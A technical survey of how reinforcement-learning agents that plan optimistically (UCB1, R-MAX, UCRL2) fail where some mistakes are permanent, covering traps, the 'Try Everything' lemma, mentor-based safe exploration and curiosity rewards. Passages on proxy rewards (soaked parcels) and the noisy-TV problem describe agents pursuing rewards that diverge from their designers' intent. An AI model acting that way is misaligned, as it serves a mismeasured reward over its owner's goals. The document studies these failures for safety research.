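# Failure modes of agents that assume a helpful world

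## What it means to plan on a helpful world

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal or score highly on some measure. Agents usually have to choose before they know how the world will respond. An agent can plan as if everything unknown will turn out well, assuming, for example, that an untested action will work, that the other player will cooperate, or that a customer is telling the truth. In some settings this is a sound method, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards, has theorems that explain why. In others it makes an agent reckless or easy to exploit. Researchers in learning theory, game playing, robotics and language models have all encountered versions of this problem, but they publish in separate literatures and have no common name for it.

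Suppose a delivery robot has 100 trips to make across a valley. It knows a road that always gives a reward of 6 per trip. There is also a bridge that nobody has tried. The bridge might be fast and give 10 on every trip (probability 0.3), be slow and give 5 on every trip (0.4), or collapse at the first crossing and give 0 (0.3).

Each of these possibilities is a world model, the agent's description of how the world, including the people and other agents in it, responds to actions. M is the set of world models that the agent has not yet ruled out. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation, such as "always take the road" or "try the bridge once, then use whichever route gives more reward". The value of a policy in a given world model is the total reward it collects on average. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the general versions, in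 which a policy may depend on the agent's whole history, as "try once and then decide" does, and the value usually counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. In the robot example, all trips count equally.

### Three ways to choose

A policy generally has a different value in each world model. Taking the bridge whenever it stands is worth 1,000 if the bridge is fast and 500 if it is slow. To compare policies, the agent has to boil such a row of numbers down to one. Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in world model ν. Three rules are standard:

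- The optimist scores each policy by its best case: max over π of max over ν in M of V(π, ν).
- The expected-value agent weights each world model by its probability w(ν) and scores each policy by the average: max over π of Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).
- The pessimist scores each policy by its worst case: max over π of min over ν in M of V(π, ν).

An optimistic agent that is unsure what an action or policy is worth uses the highest statistically plausible value, as *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes. This rule is usually called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, present the optimist alongside the expected-value agent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, started from the optimist and replaced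 its inner maximum with a minimum.

The agent needs a standard for which models count as plausible. If M held every world that anyone could describe, it would include one where each untried action leads to paradise, and the optimist's rule would be useless. Cohen and Hutter's pessimist ranks its models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover a fixed share of the total, say 95%. Many optimistic learners use confidence intervals instead. Once a model is in M, neither extreme rule uses its probability. The optimist would cross the bridge even if "fast" had a probability of 0.01, provided that was enough to stay in M.

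The optimist's formula maximises twice in a row, once over policies and once over worlds. The order makes no difference, so the agent in effect chooses the best pair of policy and world. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game with a second player, "nature", who sets the unknown probabilities within given limits. Natureminimises a pessimistic agent's reward but cooperates with an optimistic agent to maximise it. Suppose the robot knew only that the bridge holds with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Nature would set it to 0.1 if the robot were pessimistic and 0.9 if it were optimistic. The arithmetic is otherwise so similar that, in one of the paper's procedures, a programmer can switch from pessimism to optimism by reversing a sort order.

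Readers need not take the two players literally. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that in many situations nothing is actively working against the agent, so the worst-case assumption is too conservative. In those situations, nothing is working for the agent either. An agent can also use more than one rule. The algorithm in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) computes both a best-case and a worst-case estimate from the same set of plausible models.

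Sunehag and Hutter defend a looser standard of rationality than expected-value maximization, and they argue for it using bets. An expected-value agent has one probability for each outcome and takes a bet when the average payoff is positive. The optimist has a set of candidate probabilities and takes a bet when the average payoff is positive under at least one of them. If a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the optimist will bet a dollar on heads at even odds, and on another occasion it will bet a dollar on tails. A bookmaker who charged a small cut could profit by selling it both bets at once. Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent takes one bet at a time, and that when an outcome is revealed only if somebody bets on it, betting is the only way to learn. What the agent learns early can raise its later earnings. This defence seems right for a long run of small bets,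 but it is much weaker for a single bet with everything at stake.

### The bridge, worked through

Suppose first that the robot survives a collapse and can go back to the road. The policy "try the bridge once, then use the better route" yields 1,000 if the bridge is fast, 5 + 99 × 6 = 599 if it is slow, and 0 + 99 × 6 = 594 if it collapses. The expected total is 300 + 239.6 + 178.2 = 717.8, compared with 600 for always taking the road.

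A single crossing yields an average reward of 5, less than the road's 6, so trying the bridge is worthwhile only if the robot can use what it learns on later trips. Even with two trips left instead of 100, trying the bridge first yields an average total of 12.2, compared with 12 for taking the road twice.

Suppose that a collapse destroys the robot. The 594 in the collapse case becomes 0, and the average falls to 539.6, which is less than the road yields. More trips would not make trying the bridge the better choice. Over 1,000 trips, the road yields 6,000 and trying the bridge yields 5,399.6.

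| Agent | Robot survives a collapse | Collapse destroys the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist (best case) | Bridge 1,000, road 600: crosses | Bridge 1,000, road 600: crosses |
| Expected-value agent (average) | Bridge 717.8, road 600: crosses | Bridge 539.6, road 600: takes the road |
| Pessimist (worst case) | Bridge 594, road 600: takes the road | Bridge 0, road 600: takes the road |

The optimist compares the same two numbers whether the collapse is survivable or fatal, because its rule ignores the only outcome that changes. The pessimist also behaves the same way in both cases. When the collapse is survivable, it gives up 117.8 on average to avoid a possible loss of 6.

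Learning theorists score such choices by regret, the reward an agent loses by having to learn instead of acting optimally from the start. If the robot can survive a collapse, trying the bridge once gives a regret of 0, 1 or 6, depending on what the bridge turns out to be, while never trying it gives a regret of 400 if the bridge is fast. If a collapse is fatal, the largest possible regret from trying rises from 6 to 600, so never trying has the smaller worst-case regret.

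### Why optimism often works

The cleanest case for optimism comes from the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple optimistic policy for it called UCB1, after "upper confidence bound". Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent plays every machine once, and from then on it always plays the machine with the highest score:

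average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of plays on all machines together and n is the number of plays on this one. The square root is an exploration bonus, which is extra reward or estimated value that a designer adds for actions or states the agent knows little about. A machine's bonus shrinks as the agent plays it and grows slowly while the agent plays the others, so the agent never permanently stops playing any machine. The score with the bonus is the upper end of a confidence interval, and the machine's true average is very probably below it.

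Say the agent has made 1,000 plays, 900 on machine A with an average of 0.6 and 100 on machine B with an average of 0.4. The scores are 0.724 for A and 0.772 for B, so the agent plays B even though its average is lower. If it had played A 800 times and B 200 times, with the same averages, the scores would be 0.731 and 0.663, and the agent would play A.

The proof that UCB1 does well is short. UCB1 can pick an inferior machine only if the best machine has had such bad luck that its score has dropped below its true average, or the inferior machine has had correspondingly good luck, or the inferior machine's bonus is still large enough to cover the gap between their true averages. Auer and colleagues show that the two kinds of luck together cause fewer than four mistaken plays per inferior machine on average, however long the agent plays. The bonus stops covering the gap once the agent has played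 the inferior machine about 8 ln N / Δ² times, where N is the total number of plays and Δ is the gap. With two machines, a gap of 0.2 and a million plays, their bound gives fewer than 2,800 mistaken plays and a regret of about 553. Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that regret in this problem must grow at least logarithmically, so a better policy could improve only the constants.

The argument for acting on hopeful guesses applies beyond slot machines. An agent that acts on such a guess either gets the reward it hoped for or gets evidence that corrects the guess. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) and *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), which presents the UCRL2 algorithm, extended the argument to worlds where an action also changes the agent's situation.

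Optimism is also more selective than plain curiosity. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3, and another returns between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that seeks out whatever it is most uncertain about would study the first, because its range is wider. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an optimist would ignore it, because its best case is below the other's worst. But the optimist would choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over both. They describe optimistic agents as checking whether a policy is as good as it might be, not whether it is bad or very bad.

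The selectivity saves effort, but it can worsen long-run performance even where every mistake is survivable. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) studies linear bandits, where trying one action gives information about others, and proves that no algorithm based on optimism achieves the best possible long-run performance. An optimist takes an action only when it might be the best one, so it never tries an action that is certainly inferior but would reveal a lot about the rest.

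### What correction needs

A wrong guess corrects itself only if five conditions hold. These conditions are easy to overlook because slot machines satisfy them so readily.

The agent has to survive the test. The fatal bridge violates this requirement, as does an example that Sunehag and Hutter take from Hutter's earlier work, in which one action leads to the maximum reward forever, another leads to the minimum forever, and the agent cannot know which is which. No agent can guarantee a good result there. They add that an agent that destroys itself makes no further mistakes, so it would do well under a guarantee that only counts mistakes. A similar requirement applies to Thompson sampling, an alternative to optimism in which the agent draws a world model at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016)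 has to assume that the agent can recover in order to show that regret grows more slowly than time.

The agent needs honest feedback. UCB1's guarantee requires each machine to have the same expected reward on every play, regardless of what happened before. A bridge owner who pays the robot 10 for the first few crossings and 2 from then on breaks the condition. Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* surveys policies that don't need this condition. They choose partly at random, and their regret bounds hold for any assignment of rewards to the machines. But even these policies treat the reward they observe as the reward they earned, so someone who can falsify the record can defeat them too.

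Feedback can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the robot's reward depends only on speed, and spray from the river soaks the parcels on the bridge. Every crossing still gives an accurate reward of 10, which confirms the robot's guess. More data then makes the robot more confident in a plan its owner would reject.

The uncertainty also has to be learnable, meaning that more experience would remove it. If the bridge's reward were instead drawn anew on each trip, with the same probabilities of 10, 5 or 0 as before, and the robot survived the zeros, the uncertainty would be irreducible randomness, which no amount of experience removes. A robot that planned on a 10 every morning would make 500 on average instead of 600, and yesterday's 0 would not help it predict today's draw.

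*Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) describes a subtler failure of the same kind. An agent is in a state with two actions, neither of which ever leads to a second state. No finite number of failures proves that the chance of reaching the second state is zero, so an optimistic agent keeps assuming that the chance is tiny but positive and that the second state gives the maximum reward forever. If the agent is maximizing its average reward over an unlimited future, any positive chance is enough to justify trying, so it keeps trying forever and ignores the better of its two actions. Discounting future rewards avoids this, because the agent can then calculate how many attempts are worth making. Knowing in advance roughly how small the relevant probabilities can be also avoids it. Ortner notes in a footnote that Pascal's wager rests on a similarly irrefutable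 hope.

Finally, somebody has to run the test. An agent that plans only from a fixed log of past trips may choose the bridge because of an error in the log and not discover the error while it is still planning. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that this is dangerous because the agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, so a single large overestimate among the candidates can be enough to cause a heavy loss. The main argument for assuming the worst starts from this risk.

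### Who makes the assumption

Someone watching the robot drive onto the fatal bridge might say it assumes bridges hold. This description could be true in quite different ways.

If the robot is running the optimist's rule, the assumption is in the algorithm, and a programmer can point to the line of code that takes the maximum. The code still contains no belief in a friendly universe. Cohen and Hutter note that their formula makes it look "as though the pessimistic agent believes there is an adversary", when it contains only a minimum. The teammate is likewise an interpretation of the optimist's formula.

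The robot may instead be an ordinary expected-value agent whose designer left collapse out of M. The two remaining models then have probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7, trying the bridge appears to be worth about 771, and the robot crosses. Its decision rule is sound, but the designer made the assumption when choosing which models to list. One algorithm can also contain both kinds of assumption, and the two may not match. Ortner notes that the guarantees for UCRL, the forerunner of UCRL2, assume a world where the agent can get from any state to any other, while the optimistic model that UCRL plans with generally lacks that property.

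A third robot might have learned by trial and error in a simulator whose bridges never fell. It may have no set of world models to maximise over, and it crosses because crossing earned reward in training. Saying that it "assumes bridges hold" describes its behaviour and helps an observer predict what it will do next, but doesn't explain how it decides.

Each robot needs a different repair. A more cautious rule fixes the optimist, but it doesn't reliably fix the robot with the incomplete list. With collapse missing from M, a pessimist compares a worst case of 599 with the road's 600 and stays on the road by a margin of 1. If the slow bridge had yielded 7 instead of 5, the pessimist would have crossed too. The repair for that robot is to add the missing model to M. The robot from the simulator has no rule or list to edit, so its training has to include falling bridges.

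## Optimistic exploration where some mistakes are permanent

A bad pull on a slot machine doesn't stop the agent from pulling again, but in most problems an action changes the agent's situation and so what it can do next. Theorists usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which consist of states and actions. Each action in each state has an average reward and a probability of leading to each possible next state, and these numbers don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. The agent can see which state it is in, but it has to learn the average rewards and probabilities by acting.

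Some states may be traps, such as the riverbed under the fatal bridge. The best-known proofs that optimism works in MDPs assume there are no traps.

### R-MAX: paradise until proven otherwise

Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-MAX for games against an opponent. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move. Rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, Rmax.

The agent keeps a complete model of the world, which at the start is pure invention. The model includes one state that does not exist. Every action there yields Rmax and leads straight back, so an agent that reached it would collect the maximum forever. At the start, every action in every real state also yields Rmax in the model and leads to this paradise. The agent then repeats four steps:

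1. It computes the policy that does best in the model over the next T steps, and follows it for T steps or until something in the model changes from "unknown" to "known".
2. When it takes an action in a state for the first time, it replaces the invented reward with the one it received.
3. It records where the action led. After a preset number of records for the same state and action, it marks the pair as known and replaces the jump to paradise with the frequencies it observed.
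4. It computes a new policy from the updated model.

The agent always takes the action that is best in its model, and this leads it to explore because the untested parts of the model look best. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that in any stretch of T steps the agent either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of learning about an unknown state-action pair. Since the number of pairs is finite, the agent must eventually earn well, and with high probability it does so within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Researchers had used optimism as a heuristic for years, and this proof gave it a formal justification.

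In a dangerous world, step 3 can make an agent repeat a risky action many times. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge, gets a reward of 0 and survives. In its model, crossing now has a reward of 0 but still leads to paradise. With T = 10 and Rmax = 1, another crossing looks worth 0 + 9 = 9, while ten trips on a road that yields 0.6 are worth 6. So the robot keeps crossing until it has enough records. The proof requires at least (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ of them, where N is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For 10 states and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion crossings. A programmer could pick a far smaller number and give up the proof, but repeated crossings would still be a poor way to test a bridge that falls once in a thousand crossings.

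Brafman and Tennenholtz recognized this difficulty. They describe an agent whose first move has permanent consequences, because every action but one leads to a state of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge has no way to tell which action is right. They therefore score a policy by the reward it guarantees from the worst starting state, and they say their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. If a world contains a trap, the worst starting state is the trap, so an agent that falls into it can still meet the target.

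### UCRL2: choosing the world's response

R-MAX treats each action as either unknown or known well enough. UCRL2, by Jaksch and colleagues, instead uses ranges that narrow as observations come in. For each state and action, the agent calculates the average reward so far and how often each next state has followed. It then builds a confidence region around these estimates and treats every MDP inside the region as plausible.

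To plan, the agent uses extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration works out how much reward the agent can collect in i + 1 steps from what it can collect in i steps. The extended version has a second maximum inside the first:

u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of [ r̃(s, a) + max over p of Σ p(s′) u_i(s′) ]

Here u_i(s) is the most the agent could collect in i steps from state s, and r̃(s, a) is the highest plausible average reward for action a. The outer maximum is over the agent's actions, and the inner one is over the world's possible responses to each action, given by all transition probabilities p whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most a width d.

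To compute the inner maximum, the agent ranks the possible next states by value, adds d/2 to the probability of the best one, and subtracts the same total from the others, starting with the worst. Suppose an action has led to a state worth 10 in 50% of cases, one worth 6 in 30%, and one worth 0 in 20%. With d = 0.4, the best state's probability rises to 0.7 and the worst state's falls to 0, so the agent plans as if the worst state could not occur. It values the action at 8.8, although its records average 6.8.

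It takes a lot of evidence to narrow the region even this far. The formula for the width is

d = √(14 S log(2At/δ) / n)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the number of steps so far, n the number of times the agent has tried this action in this state, and δ the permitted chance of error. With three states, two actions, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, d falls to 0.4 only after about 3,570 tries. By then the agent in the example would have seen the bad outcome more than 700 times. Below about 143 tries, d exceeds 2, which is the largest difference two probability distributions can have, so the agent may imagine any outcome it likes.

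The agent computes a new policy only at the start of an episode. An episode ends once the total number of times the agent has taken some action in some state is double what it was when the episode began. The agent therefore keeps each policy long enough to test it.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is no more than

34 · D · S · √(A T log(T/δ))

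Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, this is D S √(AT). Four times as many steps only doubles it, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. D is the diameter of the MDP, which measures how long the agent needs to get from one state to another:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π]

D is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest.

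The diameter D enters the bound because it limits how much reward a mistake can lose. An agent can travel from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it misses at most D in expected reward on the way, and no state can be worse than another by more than D. Pessimistic and other cautious algorithms can't avoid this dependence on D either. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm there are MDPs in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 √(DSAT).

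### What a trap does to the guarantee

Suppose the agent can get out of a bad state with probability p on each step. Getting out takes 1/p steps on average, so D is at least 100 if p is 0.01 and at least 10,000 if p is 0.0001. In a trap, p is 0 and D is infinite. The bound on regret is then infinite too, so it holds for any agent, including one that drives off the bridge on its first trip. A large finite D can also make the bound useless, because an agent that can earn at most 1 per step cannot lose much more than T in T steps, and a large enough D pushes the bound above that. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) refines the algorithm into UCRL3, which has a smaller bound, but the bound still includes D.

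UCRL2's planning also leaves out traps. The width d shrinks with experience but never reaches zero, so the inner maximum always assigns at least a small probability to moving to the best state, whatever state the agent is in. The model therefore always contains a route to the best state, though it may not contain one between every two states. Even after a million steps on the riverbed, the agent plans as if it had a small chance of getting out.

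The diameter can also be infinite for a more harmless reason, which is that the agent can never reach some state. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give an example from the video game Breakout, where a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid screen image but no sequence of moves can produce it from an intact wall. An optimistic agent keeps trying to reach such a state, as in Ortner's example of the irrefutable hope. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which a single probability controlled the diameter. UCRL's regret over 25 million steps rose in proportion to the diameter. When the probability was set to zero, regret grew in proportion to time, meaning that the agent kept losing reward at a steady rate.

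Fruit and colleagues addressed this case with an algorithm called TUCRL. It stops assuming that an action might lead somewhere new once the agent has tried it more than about √(t/SA) times without success. With 10 states and 4 actions, the limit after a million steps is about 158 tries. The limit rises with time, so the agent occasionally considers the possibility again. But the proof requires that the agent can get back to its starting state from any state it can reach, which rules out traps. TUCRL keeps the agent from wasting time on fruitless exploration but does not protect it from destroying itself.

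### Agents that must try everything

No learner can guarantee low regret in environments with traps, so a designer might settle for less. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied a much weaker guarantee, asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up.

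Their setting is very general. The agent may face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with no resets and no need for recognisable states. Let h be everything that has happened so far. V\*(h) is the best value still available, counted as discounted future reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and V^π(h) is the value of what the agent will actually do. There are two versions of the promise:

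- Strong asymptotic optimality: in every computable environment, V\*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: in every computable environment, the average of this gap over time goes to zero with probability 1. The agent may go on making large mistakes if they become rare enough.

Both versions count only rewards from the present onward. For a robot on the riverbed with no rewards to come, V\*(h) is 0 and so is the value of whatever it does. The gap is zero, so the robot is acting optimally by definition, even if its own mistake put it there.

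Cohen and colleagues show that it isn't, provided the true environment satisfies what they call the No Heaven Assumption. The assumption is that no way of acting has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward occasionally. Almost any realistic environment seems to satisfy the assumption.

Under this assumption, they prove a "Try Everything" lemma about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. If such an agent can recognise a kind of situation that keeps coming up, then with probability 1 it will, infinitely often, carry out any given plan that a computer could follow, for any given number of steps, from that kind of situation.

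The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent can press a red button repeatedly, but presses it 20 times and then never again. A second world is identical to the real one until the 21st press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A computer could simulate this world, so by assumption the agent must do well in it. Since the agent never presses the button a 21st time, its experience and behaviour are the same in both worlds. In the second world, pressing the button is worth 1 at every opportunity, but the No Heaven Assumption keeps the agent's actual value from approaching 1. The gap never closes, so the agent fails to do well in the second world, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any other number of presses. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered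 him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which some plan of fixed length would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, if the event stays accessible, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that it has still not happened is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. So with probability 1, either the event happens or at some point it stops being accessible, which proves the theorem. The result for weakly optimal agents is almost the same, except that the dangerous situation has to come up in a lasting share of all time steps.

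If the event is the agent's destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or, after some time, it never again gets a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with any fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because they reason that anything able to do much in the physical world can also come to harm. They mention that mental hospitals keep pens from patients for this reason. They grant that the word would not suit a chess program.

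The term "incapacitated" is the least secure part of the result. Suppose someone kept making the world safer, so that the agent's most dangerous action had a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent this year, one in a million the next, and so on toward zero. Destruction would then count as inaccessible even though the agent had lost no other ability. The theorem also sets no deadline, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time before it is destroyed or incapacitated. But neither point helps an agent in a world that stays dangerous.

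### Where the hopeful assumption sits

The theorem covers every asymptotically optimal agent, and the leading examples, including Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, are not optimists. BayesExp and Inq explore when they expect to learn a lot by doing so. Optimistic agents achieve weak asymptotic optimality, but only in a restricted set of environments.

These agents were all designed to meet the same standard. An agent that must do well in every computable environment must also do well in the one where the next press of the button leads to maximum reward forever, however unlikely that is. R-MAX has this outcome written into its model. For the other agents, it comes from the definition of success and appears nowhere in the code.

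By contrast, a Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected value, like the expected-value agent in the bridge example, and assigns a probability to every world model it considers. Cohen and colleagues show with a small example how such an agent can stop exploring. One action always yields a reward of 0.5. Another, say pulling a lever, yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the lever never yielding 1 and 1/4 to it yielding 1 from the start, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting times. It discounts future rewards by 10% per step.

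At the first step, pulling the lever once and going back to the safe action if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never pulling is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. But suppose it pulls the lever at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the lever never gives a reward is now 102/103, and another pull is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never pulls it again. If the lever starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never collect them, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The agent stops because it thinks it is too unlikely to be missing anything, even though a failed pull here loses only one step's reward. The case for stopping is stronger where a failed test could be fatal. But the agent's safety still depends on its probabilities, and an agent that underestimated the danger could run the fatal test.

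### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a Bayesian agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, about the world or about the mentor's habits, the more likely it is to hand over control. The mentor then chooses the actions while Mentee watches. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward.

Mentee has two guarantees, provided that it doesn't put ever more weight on the distant future. The probability that it hands control to the mentor goes to zero, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has a finite amount to learn. And in the long run, its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's.

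The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. Formally, Mentee only needs to give the mentor's policy some probability at the outset. But safety depends entirely on an assumption outside the mathematics, that the mentor will not cause the disaster in question. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They also say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own judgement. The guarantee would hold even then, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the same history, and in a trap the mentor would do no better.

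Mentee's test environment was a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, and it handed over control in only about 7% of steps. The comparison with the other agents favors Mentee, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were. But the experiment shows that an agent can rely on a mentor for caution and still become better than the mentor at the task.

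### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Mentee has to keep a probability for every computable world, which no real machine could do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this with a simpler check of whether the present situation resembles one in which the mentor has already shown what to do.

In their model, an action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, at that step. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs, and small risks matter much more in a product than in a sum. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's demonstrations.

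They first show that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They also give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for an agent to learn in a world without catastrophes. As the time horizon grows, the algorithm's rate of asking for help falls to zero and its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

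In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this from surviving to earning reward in MDPs with traps and no resets. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor for help. They prove that both the number of questions and the regret grow more slowly than time. They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point, so if the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, the reward it loses at every step there counts towards its regret. They criticise asymptotic optimality for not counting this loss.

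The mentor must always be available, answer before the agent acts, and follow a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. The mentor may be mediocre, but the agent is then guaranteed only a mediocre result, and a reckless mentor would produce a reckless agent. An action the mentor takes in one situation must also be nearly as good in similar ones, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. They describe an earlier result by Kosoy that requires a better mentor, one that takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The agent can then approach optimal reward, but only when the number of states is finite.

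However, the agent may have to ask a great many questions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions over T steps are both T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, the bound is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten.

The algorithm also needs to measure similarity perfectly, and experiments suggest that real agents can't come close. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor to take over for the rest of the level. Every method of deciding when to ask had moderate success at best, and some sophisticated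 detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step. It worked because running to the wall is harmless, so asking late still helped. If the wall had been a trap, the agent would often have asked too late.

### Caution without a helper

Often there is nobody to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) instead let the agent abstain safely. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows a policy it has already learned, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. If it abstains, it doesn't find out what the policy would have earned.

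They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, as standard bandit algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Even a cautious agent has no safe way to learn if every situation is far from familiar, and in that case no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will shrink.

Their algorithm draws a boundary around the situations in which the learned policy is known to work, and widens it when the agent has more time to make up for mistakes. The agent always abstains outside the boundary. Inside it, the agent acts unless it has enough evidence that acting does harm, so it is still optimistic about untested actions. Average regret shrinks toward zero if each situation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution and if rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar. The second condition limits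 the harm this optimism can do, because rewards cannot drop to catastrophic levels close to familiar situations. A bridge that holds one weight but collapses under a slightly greater one would violate that condition.

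## Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

Staying close to the familiar does little to help an agent reach a distant reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, so an agent that moves at random may never score and so have nothing to learn from. Designers often respond by supplementing the task's reward with an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own program generates.

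One popular intrinsic reward is for surprise. The agent keeps a model that predicts what it will see next, and the worse the prediction, the more the agent earns. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define this curiosity reward as

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

The curiosity reward in these experiments was the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. A model predicts badly where it has little data, so rewarding large errors should lead the agent to places where it can learn something. This reasoning assumes that the agent can learn to predict whatever surprises it.

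In many games the assumption works well. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with no task reward, and the best version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of bricks gets harder to predict as the agent hits more of them. Losing the last life brings back the original, familiar wall, which earns little curiosity reward, so the agent learned to stay alive.

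### The error on a fair coin

Suppose the agent can flip a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and its model predicts a number q. The expected squared error is

½q² + ½(1 − q)² = ¼ + (q − ½)²

The best prediction is ½, and it still has an error of ¼. An agent with nothing left to learn about the coin therefore earns ¼ per flip for as long as it keeps flipping, and four flips earn as much as a task reward of 1.

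If the model predicts the average of the n flips it has seen, its expected error on the next flip is 1/4 + 1/(4n). The first term is irreducible randomness, and the second is uncertainty that the model can reduce by seeing more flips. After 100 flips, 99% of the reward comes from the first term. Over 1,000 flips, the agent collects a total reward of about 250. If it were instead rewarded only for the reduction in error from each flip, the total it earned after the first flip could never exceed 0.25.

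Burda and colleagues tested this weakness in a three-dimensional maze by adding a television and an action that changed the channel, so the agent could surprise itself without going anywhere. The television slowed learning drastically, but in longer runs some agents still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. This effect is milder than in the usual description of the "noisy-TV problem", where the agent gets stuck in front of the screen.

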